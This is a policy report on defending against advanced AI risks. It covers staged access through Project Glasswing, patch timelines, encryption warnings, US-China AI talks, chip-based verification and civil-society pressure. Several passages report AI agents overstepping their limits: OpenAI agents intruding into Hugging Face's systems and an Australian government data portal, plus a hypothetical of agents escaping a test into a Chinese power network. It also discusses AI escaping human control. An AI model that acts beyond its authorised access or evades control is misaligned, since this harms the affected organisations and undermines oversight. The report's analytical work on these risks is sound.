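Defenders therefore have to work backwards from the end of the interval. Suppose they have 26 weeks. A team with early access finds a serious flaw in week 4 and takes two weeks to confirm it. If the software's maker uses the full 90 days that researchers usually allow before publishing a flaw, the fix arrives in week 19. Customers who need eight weeks to test and install it finish in week 27, a week too late. If the maker needs only two weeks, those customers finish in week 16. Once a team has found more flaws than anyone can repair, faster repair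 and installation matter more than further searching.

### Protective measures, from fastest to slowest

The times below are rough estimates for a country whose agencies already work reasonably well.

| Measure | Who pays | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Warn likely targets | Government; recipients give staff time | Hours to days |
| Give defenders early access to a model | Developer; defenders give staff time | Days to weeks |
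| Repair software | Software makers and volunteers; users bear the downtime | Days to months |
| Screen DNA orders | DNA suppliers and their customers | Days or weeks to update a screen; a year or more to make screening compulsory |
| Prepare manual fallbacks | Service operators, through bills or taxes | Weeks for a basic plan; months to train staff |
| Watch for new diseases | Government | Weeks to add a test at existing sites; years to build a network |
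| Hold reserves of money and staff | Taxpayers and insurers | Weeks to pay out money; a year or more to train people |

Warnings are easy to send, but many recipients don't act on them. In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sent 1,754 warnings about vulnerable devices. The owners repaired, shielded or disconnected 852 of them, or 49%, though some would have done so without a warning.

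Staged access gives defenders the model before attackers have anything like it. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. This is good evidence that early access helps organisations that have engineers ready to act on the results.

A software fix protects only the systems on which it is installed. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England, although Microsoft had published the fix 59 days earlier. Installation is slow partly because staff have to check that an update won't crash other systems, and because many updates require downtime. Attackers are getting faster. Digital Today reports that they exploited one newly disclosed flaw within 20 hours and another in under 10. If staff can't repair an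 essential system that quickly, they should disconnect it from the internet or limit who can reach it.

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening is one of the few measures that can prevent a biological attack, but its record is mixed. In a 2023 test by MIT researchers, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that screening should have caught. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After updates, the software detected about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

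Screening software can evidently improve fast, but the improvements only help at suppliers that use it. The US government's 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement. A law requiring every supplier to screen would close more of the gap than another improvement to the software.

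Manual fallbacks have helped restore at least one power grid after an attack. In December 2015 attackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours, but the control centres still weren't fully working two months later. A utility that had replaced those engineers with software could not do the same. Operators of essential services should therefore work out whether they could run by hand, and for how many days.

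Disease surveillance gives officials more time to respond once an outbreak has begun. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage. Health officials offered a vaccine to every child in the city aged one to nine, and nobody developed paralysis. Early warning helps a lot when a disease spreads fast. If infections double every four days, an outbreak found 12 days sooner is an eighth of the size. Polio was an easy case, though, because the scientists knew what to look for and doctors already had a vaccine. Finding an unknown pathogen requires sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more and gives results that take longer to interpret.

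Emergency funding can stop a cyberattack from bankrupting its victims. In February 2024, criminals disabled Change Healthcare, a company that handles payments for American doctors and hospitals. Within 17 days, the government's Medicare programme started advancing money to these providers. It paid out more than $3.2 billion and had recovered over 96% of it by June. Medicare could act quickly because it already had the money, the legal authority and the providers' account details. Skilled incident responders are harder to provide at short notice. The European Union has set aside €36 million over three years for a reserve of private incident-response teams, or €12 million a year for 27 countries. The reserve might help with a few serious attacks, but not with hundreds on the same day.

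### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the largest trial so far of staged access for defenders. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that make or run widely used software. The eleven partners Anthropic named at the launch were seven big technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Amazon's cloud business), the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare.

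Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Outsiders can't check that total, because the partners are withholding most details until users are safe. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws in these projects that it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were serious.

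Repairs fell far behind disclosures. By May, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 repairs, or 12%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which does not match Anthropic's own total.

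The main obstacle is a shortage of people. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The 680 projects received an average of about seven and a half reports each, and a serious flaw takes about two weeks to repair, so a volunteer fixing them one at a time would need about 15 weeks. Companies using a separate Anthropic tool repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code with their own staff.

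Some reports also described nothing that needed repair. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, analysed 34 of the reports he received. Nineteen described no vulnerability, and he confirmed six as low severity. Anthropic had by then sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. The 12% is therefore probably lower than the share of real flaws that maintainers have repaired.

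VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have used only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and concludes that the company exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence, since the point of finding flaws early is to repair them before anyone uses them. The complaint about secrecy is stronger. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic is in effect asking people to trust it. The company could publish its partners' repair rates without describing any flaws.

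Glasswing has been good at finding flaws but, so far, bad at getting open-source software repaired. Paying engineers to help maintainers would probably do more good than another scan. If 200 engineers each dealt with one outstanding report a week, they would clear the remaining 4,458 in about 22 weeks, within a six-month lag. At $250,000 a year each, they would cost about $21 million. The weekly rate is a guess, but even five times that sum would be small for the companies that depend on this software.

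Anthropic is instead shortening its deadlines, and from January 2027 will allow 30 days before publishing serious flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline may hurry a company that has been putting off repairs, but it doesn't give volunteers more time to make them. Anthropic promises to try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

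### The encryption warnings

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical method for attacking the mathematical problems behind some encryption. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* explains that the work concerned post-quantum encryption, a newer kind meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic said nobody could use the method for a practical attack.

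Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. It told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger standards. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, but would not say which companies were involved, so Anthropic may or may not have been the source, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others supported the upgrade in a joint statement, quoted in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

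The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The White House repeated this on 3 December, CNA reported. The two messages can both be true, because an enemy can copy files that are safely encrypted today and read them years later if someone finds a weakness in the encryption.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca put this as a simple rule. Data is at risk if

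x + y > z,

where x is the number of years it must stay secret, y is the number of years the upgrade will take, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, its upgrade takes three, and the old encryption fails in ten. Since 23 is greater than 10, the hospital should start now. A login code that expires in a minute is safe until somebody can actually break the encryption.

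Upgrading can't protect files that an enemy has already copied, but finishing a year earlier protects another year's records. American and British officials want organisations to finish by the start of 2031, but only 27% of companies were on course to upgrade in time, according to one report cited by ITPro. The NSA recommends isolating and monitoring systems that staff can't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

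Anthropic's published result concerned the kind of encryption that people are supposed to adopt, but it isn't a good reason to delay the switch. Organisations can use an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both, and can build systems that let staff replace either one later.

The government handled the warning fairly well. It asked for an upgrade that experts already recommended, so organisations lose little if the discovery proves minor. But the head of Cloudflare, a large internet company, said he had been briefed and couldn't yet share the details. Small companies had no briefing and had to choose what to upgrade first without knowing which systems were most exposed. Officials could share that information with everyone as soon as it was safe, while keeping the method secret.

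### Whether defences can keep pace in biology

The case against relying on adaptation is strongest in biology. A software company can write one fix and copy it to millions of machines, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and then injected into one person at a time. Chinese scientists' sequence of the genome of the Covid-19 virus became public in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, a record time of nearly eleven months. The G7 countries have backed a target of 100 days for future vaccines, but even in that time, infections that double every ten days would double ten times, to about a thousand times as many.

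Defenders also can't use the interval to finish a vaccine for a pathogen that nobody has made, whereas they can find and repair a software flaw before anyone attacks it. They don't know how long the interval is for biological threats, because UK AISI tested only cyber skills and warned against applying its estimate to anything else.

Some protections work even when nobody has identified the pathogen. Good respirators, cleaner indoor air and DNA screening would help against many diseases, and governments can buy respirators within months if factories have capacity. Scientists can also develop prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses. Attackers have to do slow and difficult laboratory work too, which gives defenders more time than they would have against an attack carried out entirely in software.

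Biological defences take years to build and would still let through some of the harm, perhaps much of it. Developers should therefore restrict dangerous biological abilities for much longer than cyber abilities, and governments should be much more reluctant to accept the publication of model weights that contain dangerous biological abilities.

### Who gets early access

Nearly all the partners Anthropic named at Glasswing's launch were large American companies. Their smaller competitors had to defend their products without the model. Anthropic worked with the US government before expanding the programme and plans to extend it to allied governments, so other countries may have to wait longer.

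The benefits spread beyond the partners. A repair to Linux or Firefox protects any organisation that installs it, whether a clinic in Nairobi or a bank in New York. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Anthropic also let partners share their findings with regulators and open-source maintainers. But none of this fixes weaknesses in software written for a single organisation. Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools.

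Open-weight models can help those left out. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The article also gives the opposing argument that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both points are sound, and they favour helping hospitals before equally strong models become public.

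Giving everyone access at once would be dangerous too. Suppose each partner has a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker misuse its access within six months. With 50 partners, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. With 200 partners, it is about 63%.

A shared scanning service would reach more organisations while adding fewer accounts. One vetted team, at a national cyber agency or a nonprofit, could check the software of 300 small hospitals and help them install the fixes. Developers could give such teams, including those in poorer countries, some of the first places in any programme, and publish the rules they use to choose everyone else.

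## Working with other governments

Most of the powers described so far stop at a country's border. A judge can't switch off a model running in another country, and an inspector can't walk into a data centre there. Tracing an attack is also harder across borders. Hugging Face took days to learn that the agents in its systems came from OpenAI, even though American officials can telephone both companies. A government can slow its own developers without anyone's permission, but it may not dare to if it expects a rival to use the time to overtake it.

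### The race as a game

Suppose two countries each decide whether to restrain their developers or let them race. The scores below are invented, and higher is better. Country A's score comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains a point by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and score 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

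Verification changes the choice. Suppose the countries agree to hold back, and inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to start racing too. A cheat then scores 4 if nobody notices and 1 if somebody does, which averages 4 − 3d. Keeping the agreement is better when

4 − 3d < 3, or d > 1/3.

So the inspectors can miss many violations and cheating will still not be worth the risk. But they would have to catch a much larger share of cheats if a secret lead were more valuable. If it were worth 10 instead of 4, they would need to catch 78%.

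Fear of losing control also changes the game. Suppose any race, even by one country, carries a 10% chance of an AI disaster that leaves both countries with a payoff of −10. Racing alone now averages 2.6, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither country gains by racing if the other holds back. But if B races anyway, A still does slightly better by racing too (−0.1 instead of −1). With these numbers, a country does better by holding back only if it is at least 69% sure the other will too. Inspections then help mainly by reassuring each country that the other is holding back.

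Much of the disagreement about international agreements is about which of these games the United States and China are playing.

### What governments can set up, and how soon

The times are rough estimates for governments that want an agreement.

| Option | Time needed | What exists in early December 2026 | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct line for incidents | Days to weeks | A US-China agreement to create one | Public rules on what to report, how fast and to whom |
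| Shared warnings | Days to weeks | Joint alerts by allied cyber agencies | A dependable route between rivals |
| Joint testing | Weeks to months | A network of national AI institutes | China's participation |
| Common triggers | Months | Companies' own thresholds | A definition that governments share |
| Agreed prohibitions | Months to years | A spoken US-China understanding on military AI | A written text and a way to check it |
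| Verified slowdown | A year or more | Research proposals | Political support and tested inspection methods |

### The US-China channel

President Trump and President Xi agreed on the direct line in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

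The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI". The missing details matter much more than the name. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the article, asked whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who sits at each end of the line.

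It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, but named no official as its source. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of that meeting. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count it as the promised exchange.

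Even an unfinished channel could be useful. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and get into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials see an attack from American IP addresses and have to decide within hours whether it is deliberate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case.

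A short first message could give the time, the network addresses, the systems the agents may have reached and whether the company has stopped the agents. The Chinese operator could then block the traffic, and the American company would not have to reveal anything about how its model works. A government could abuse the line by passing off a deliberate attack as an accident. The receiving side should therefore judge the message by what happens next, such as whether the intrusion stops and whether the sender keeps the records and answers questions about them.

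The channel's greatest weakness may be that it is part of the trade talks between China and the US. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue within those talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, also led the dialogue. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and in late November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*).

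The emergency line should still work if the trade talks collapse. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Duty officers on both sides who test the line every week would be more dependable than two senior politicians. Trump and Xi could agree to this arrangement at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where VOA expects them to meet again.

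### Warnings, tests and shared triggers

Allied cyber agencies, including those of the United States, Britain and Australia, have published joint warnings for years. Rival governments need a firmer rule for warning each other, because a government that has just had an embarrassing accident has a reason to keep quiet. In April 1986 the Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl disaster only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later governments adopted a treaty that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and it took effect the following month. After a scare, governments can evidently adopt a treaty very quickly if it contains only a duty to warn.

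Governments already have a network for joint testing. National AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, including Kenya, Singapore, the United States and Britain, formed it in November 2024. They have tested models together, partly to learn why laboratories get different results from the same model. The conflicting tests of Astra showed that such differences are a serious problem.

China did not join. But before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could start with a Chinese open-weight model. Its weights are public, so each side could run its own tests and compare results without revealing secrets.

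Common triggers would require more agreement. In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised in Seoul to work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the next AI summit, but that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, passed without any. The subject has come up again in talks between the US and China. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, based on interviews with people close to the talks, lists the questions as what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report. Abiri (2026) argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, that the talks should turn next to what developers must do before they release a system.

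The easiest trigger to agree on would be an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. Both sides could recognise it from network records without having to agree about superintelligence.

### The United Nations and the European Union

On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks, the Associated Press reported. The Council is one of the few international bodies that can bind every country. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws against helping terrorists and other private groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could require similar laws on dangerous AI models.

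But the United States and China can each veto such an order, and they disagree about the UN's role. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Council is therefore unlikely to produce the first agreement between them. It could more realistically take a rule that both have already accepted and extend it to all other countries. The UN General Assembly has also created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI, which give smaller countries a voice, but neither can issue orders.

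The European Union has more practical power, because it can restrict models in its market and receives incident reports from American companies. It also includes the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. A bill in the US Congress could force ASML to stop supplying and servicing equipment in China, and EU trade ministers have discussed it, according to UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China*. An agreement that relies on controlling chips would be hard to enforce without European cooperation.

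### Prohibitions and the problem of checking them

The Shenzhen meeting produced the closest thing to a new US-China prohibition. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control, and did not mention limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

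The understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer. Human involvement could mean that a commander confirms every strike or approves a week of drone attacks with one signature. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

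Negotiators can avoid some of this trouble by banning what they can observe. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, because each could detect such tests from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, and banned the larger ones only later. Computing hardware is the easiest part of AI development to observe.

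### Verification through chips and data centres

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Inspectors would need to know how many chips a country has, where they are and what they are used for.

**Counting chips** would start at the factories. Most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, so its records could show how many it made and who bought them. An agreement could set up a register that lists each chip and require owners to report sales and breakdowns. This would work poorly for chips made in China, unless China lets inspectors into its factories.

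**Finding data centres** is possible today. An AI chip of the kind common in 2024 needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its server and cooling are included, so 100,000 of them draw about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but the images can't show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

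**Checking the work** is the hardest part. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a method with four steps:

1. Each chip occasionally records a short digital fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a full record of every large training run.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and check that their fingerprints match the declared runs.
4. They repeat small pieces of a run to make sure the record is genuine.

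Random checks of registered chips can be an effective way to detect forbidden runs. If a country secretly used 1% of its registered chips for such a run, and inspectors checked 300 registered chips at random, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one of the chips used. But they would find nothing if the run used only unregistered chips.

Nobody has tried this system between rival countries. It would need changes to the chips' software or hardware that both sides trusted, and a way to repeat parts of a training run without exposing company secrets. Reinforcement learning makes checking even harder, because the model spends much of its training producing answers, which looks a lot like answering customers' requests.

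Governments could verify a simple rule within months, such as a freeze on very large new data centres, but they could not yet verify a promise to stop one kind of research inside existing ones. A first agreement might combine satellite images, factory records, visits to declared sites, and protection for employees who report secret sites.

### What export controls and smuggling show

The United States already tries to control who gets advanced chips, and its experience shows how well such controls can be enforced. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range spans more than a factor of ten, and inspectors can't properly sample chips when their number is so uncertain.

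Nvidia, the main chip supplier, has itself come under suspicion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied in a statement to two House committees that the company had diverted banned chips, but Representative Ro Khanna said lawmakers still need to find out what Huang and the board knew (City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026)).

A nearby server could help verify a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than five milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 750 kilometres away. This could prove that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in China, but someone in China might still be renting it over the internet.

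A US rule that took effect on 19 November covers such rentals when certain overseas data centres provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some existing operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. One unnamed source said the rule could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5, originally expected in November, until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing power.

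Those estimates come from a few people with an interest in the outcome, and GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule. If the estimates are right, defenders would get several more months to repair software before strong open-weight models catch up. The controls can't stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says it has disrupted attempts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that the gains in Kimi K3 came from distillation.

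Export controls may also make verification harder. Nvidia has stopped shipping its H200 chip to China, and Bessent said there were few orders there because the Chinese were building their own chips. The more China uses its own chips, the less outsiders could rely on factory records to check an agreement. China's foreign ministry also calls the controls "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

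The United States could instead license some chip sales to data centres that accept inspectors. China might refuse, and American critics would object to strengthening a military rival. But the offer would give Beijing a reason to accept inspections, which the current controls do not.

### Would a rival cheat?

People who expect cheating can point to the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a vast secret programme to make them. The treaty had no inspectors, and the work could take place in buildings that looked like ordinary laboratories. Much AI research is even easier to hide. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, sees almost no chance of an AI arms control treaty soon.

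A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union turned out much better. The two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and had eliminated nearly 2,700 by 1991. Inspectors watched the destruction and were stationed outside a missile factory in each country for years. The two sides distrusted each other deeply, but missiles are large, easy to count and slow to rebuild. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile, so even good verification may not last for ever.

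Data centres, like missile factories, are harder to hide than secret laboratories, so a limit on large training runs is more promising than a ban on an idea. Other governments also need enough time to respond to a violation. If a government that cheated could turn a three-month lead into permanent dominance, catching it after four months would be useless.

Whether a slowdown gives up the lead depends on how long it lasts. If American developers are six months ahead and pause for two months while Chinese developers keep working, the lead falls to four months. An eight-month pause would lose it altogether, and several short pauses could do the same. Secret progress by Chinese developers or stolen model weights would also make the true lead smaller than it looks. Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and a government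 that believes him will accept only a short pause unless China joins.

The best reply is that a lead offers a country little protection from its own AI. If an American model escaped human control, a six-month lead over China would not help Americans, and the Chinese would suffer too. Both governments say they worry about this. According to Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

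Such statements are easy to make, and neither government has publicly slowed a developer at the other's request. A long one-sided pause would leave a country worse off if the other cheated, so it makes sense to begin with steps that don't carry that risk, such as a warning line, a test of a public model and advice on containing agents.

### Countries without frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier AI developer to regulate, but their citizens face the same risks. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times. 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見* reports that Australia and China agreed in November to hold a regular dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications. A country like Australia that talks to both China and the United States could pass warnings between them when they are not speaking to each other.

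**Procurement** is probably the fastest tool, because a government can change its requirements for suppliers without passing a new law. A health ministry could buy only from AI companies that agree to report intrusions by their agents within 24 hours, provide a tested fallback and let the national AI institute examine their models. The contract would bind only companies that want the ministry's business, but those are likely to include the largest developers.

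Conditions on **market access** can influence companies that don't sell to governments. A small country has little leverage alone, since a developer that earns 1% of its revenue there may prefer to leave. If twenty such countries set the same conditions, the developer would risk losing 20% of its revenue by leaving. The countries could agree to accept one another's test results, so that the developer faces one set of tests instead of twenty.

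**Control over supplies** gives some countries far more influence than their size suggests. South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that AI chips need. Countries that host large data centres, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, can require operators to identify their biggest customers, keep records and shut down a dangerous model on request. If these countries press too hard, developers can build elsewhere and the United States or China may retaliate.

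These countries can also make joint demands. It would be useful to demand that Washington and Beijing pass on any warning about an AI incident within a day to every country whose systems the incident may have reached. Regional governments in large countries can also act early. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that cooperation may move slowly at the US federal level but that California could try it first and build trust. California can't sign a treaty, but its testers could compare methods with foreign institutes while national governments are still negotiating.

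## What civil society, workers and the public can do

Governments often act on AI only after somebody outside government has shown them a danger or pressured them to deal with one. A charity, a trade union or a few worried engineers can sometimes do this within days. It is harder to show that these groups changed a decision, because officials and companies respond to several pressures at once.

### Methods outside government

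| Method | How it puts pressure on a decision | Time to a first result | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing and investigation | Outsiders establish facts that a company or agency missed or kept quiet | Days for a public model; months if the company must open its records | Good at exposing problems, less reliable at getting them fixed |
| Incident database | A public list shows that an event was not a one-off | Days to add a case; years to show a pattern | Weak |
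| Lawsuit | An injured person asks a court for compensation or an order | Days for an urgent order; usually years for a verdict | Some companies have changed products while a case continued |
| Complaint to a regulator | Someone tells an authority which duty a company broke | Weeks to years | Mixed |
| Open letter | Signatures show who agrees | Days | Good for attention, weak for decisions |
| Staff pressure | The company risks losing people it needs | Days to months | Strong in a few cases |
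| Public resignation | An insider gives up a job to be heard | Hours | Strong for attention |
| Shareholder action | Investors propose a report or policy and vote on it | Up to a year | Weak |
| Campaigning and voting | Politicians fear losing their seats | Months to years | Strong on local data centres, uncertain on frontier models |
| Citizens' assembly | Randomly chosen people hear evidence and recommend a policy | Months to a year | Good in Ireland; little on AI |

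Outside investigators can find what official tests miss. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of two diesel Volkswagens on the road and found far more nitrogen oxides than the official laboratory tests had. They published their results in May 2014. Regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year before it admitted cheating in September 2015.

Anyone can test a released AI model on the day it comes out, though the company may close a researcher's account for trying to break the safeguards. An incident inside a company is much harder to investigate, because the company holds the records. METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to study the Hugging Face breach. Before starting, an investigator who depends on a company's cooperation should get its written promise not to edit or block the findings, and permission to say which records the company withheld.

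The nonprofit AI Incident Database has collected more than a thousand cases, mostly from the press. It helps journalists and legislators find similar events quickly, but it can't include incidents that nobody has made public.

Lawsuits can lead a company to change its product long before a verdict. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The company launched parental controls 34 days later. The lawsuit was probably a large part of the reason, but OpenAI also faced heavy press coverage and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Suing over a future catastrophe is much harder, because US federal courts require plaintiffs to show an actual or imminent injury of their own. A hospital could meet that requirement if an AI agent had already broken into its computer systems.

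Anyone can complain to a regulator, and it costs little. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to stop OpenAI from releasing new models. The FTC was investigating OpenAI by July, but the investigation concerned personal data and false statements about people, and the agency did not stop any releases. A complaint is more likely to succeed if it names a specific duty that the company allegedly broke. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by its own safety framework, which would have violated California's SB 53. OpenAI denied the allegation, but officials could check it against the company's published documents.

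Shareholders have limited influence. In 2024 a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI won 37.5% of the vote, an unusually high share, but it failed and would not have bound the company had it passed. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. As of September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to list their shares.

Citizens' assemblies are too slow for an emergency. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens began discussing abortion in November 2016, and the referendum that followed its advice took place 18 months later. An assembly could still be useful beforehand, for instance by recommending how much risk the public should accept in return for faster medical progress.

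### Three open letters

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, organised the first two letters in the table. AI company employees signed the third. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on launch day, and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 five days later. Most signers had therefore agreed before the public saw the letter.

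| | Pause letter | Superintelligence statement | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | October 2025 | 28 July 2026 |
| Demand | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | US government help in building tools to slow AI development, if that becomes necessary |
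| Signatories | Over 1,000 early on and over 30,000 later, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio | Over 800 at launch, including Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry | Staff of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki |
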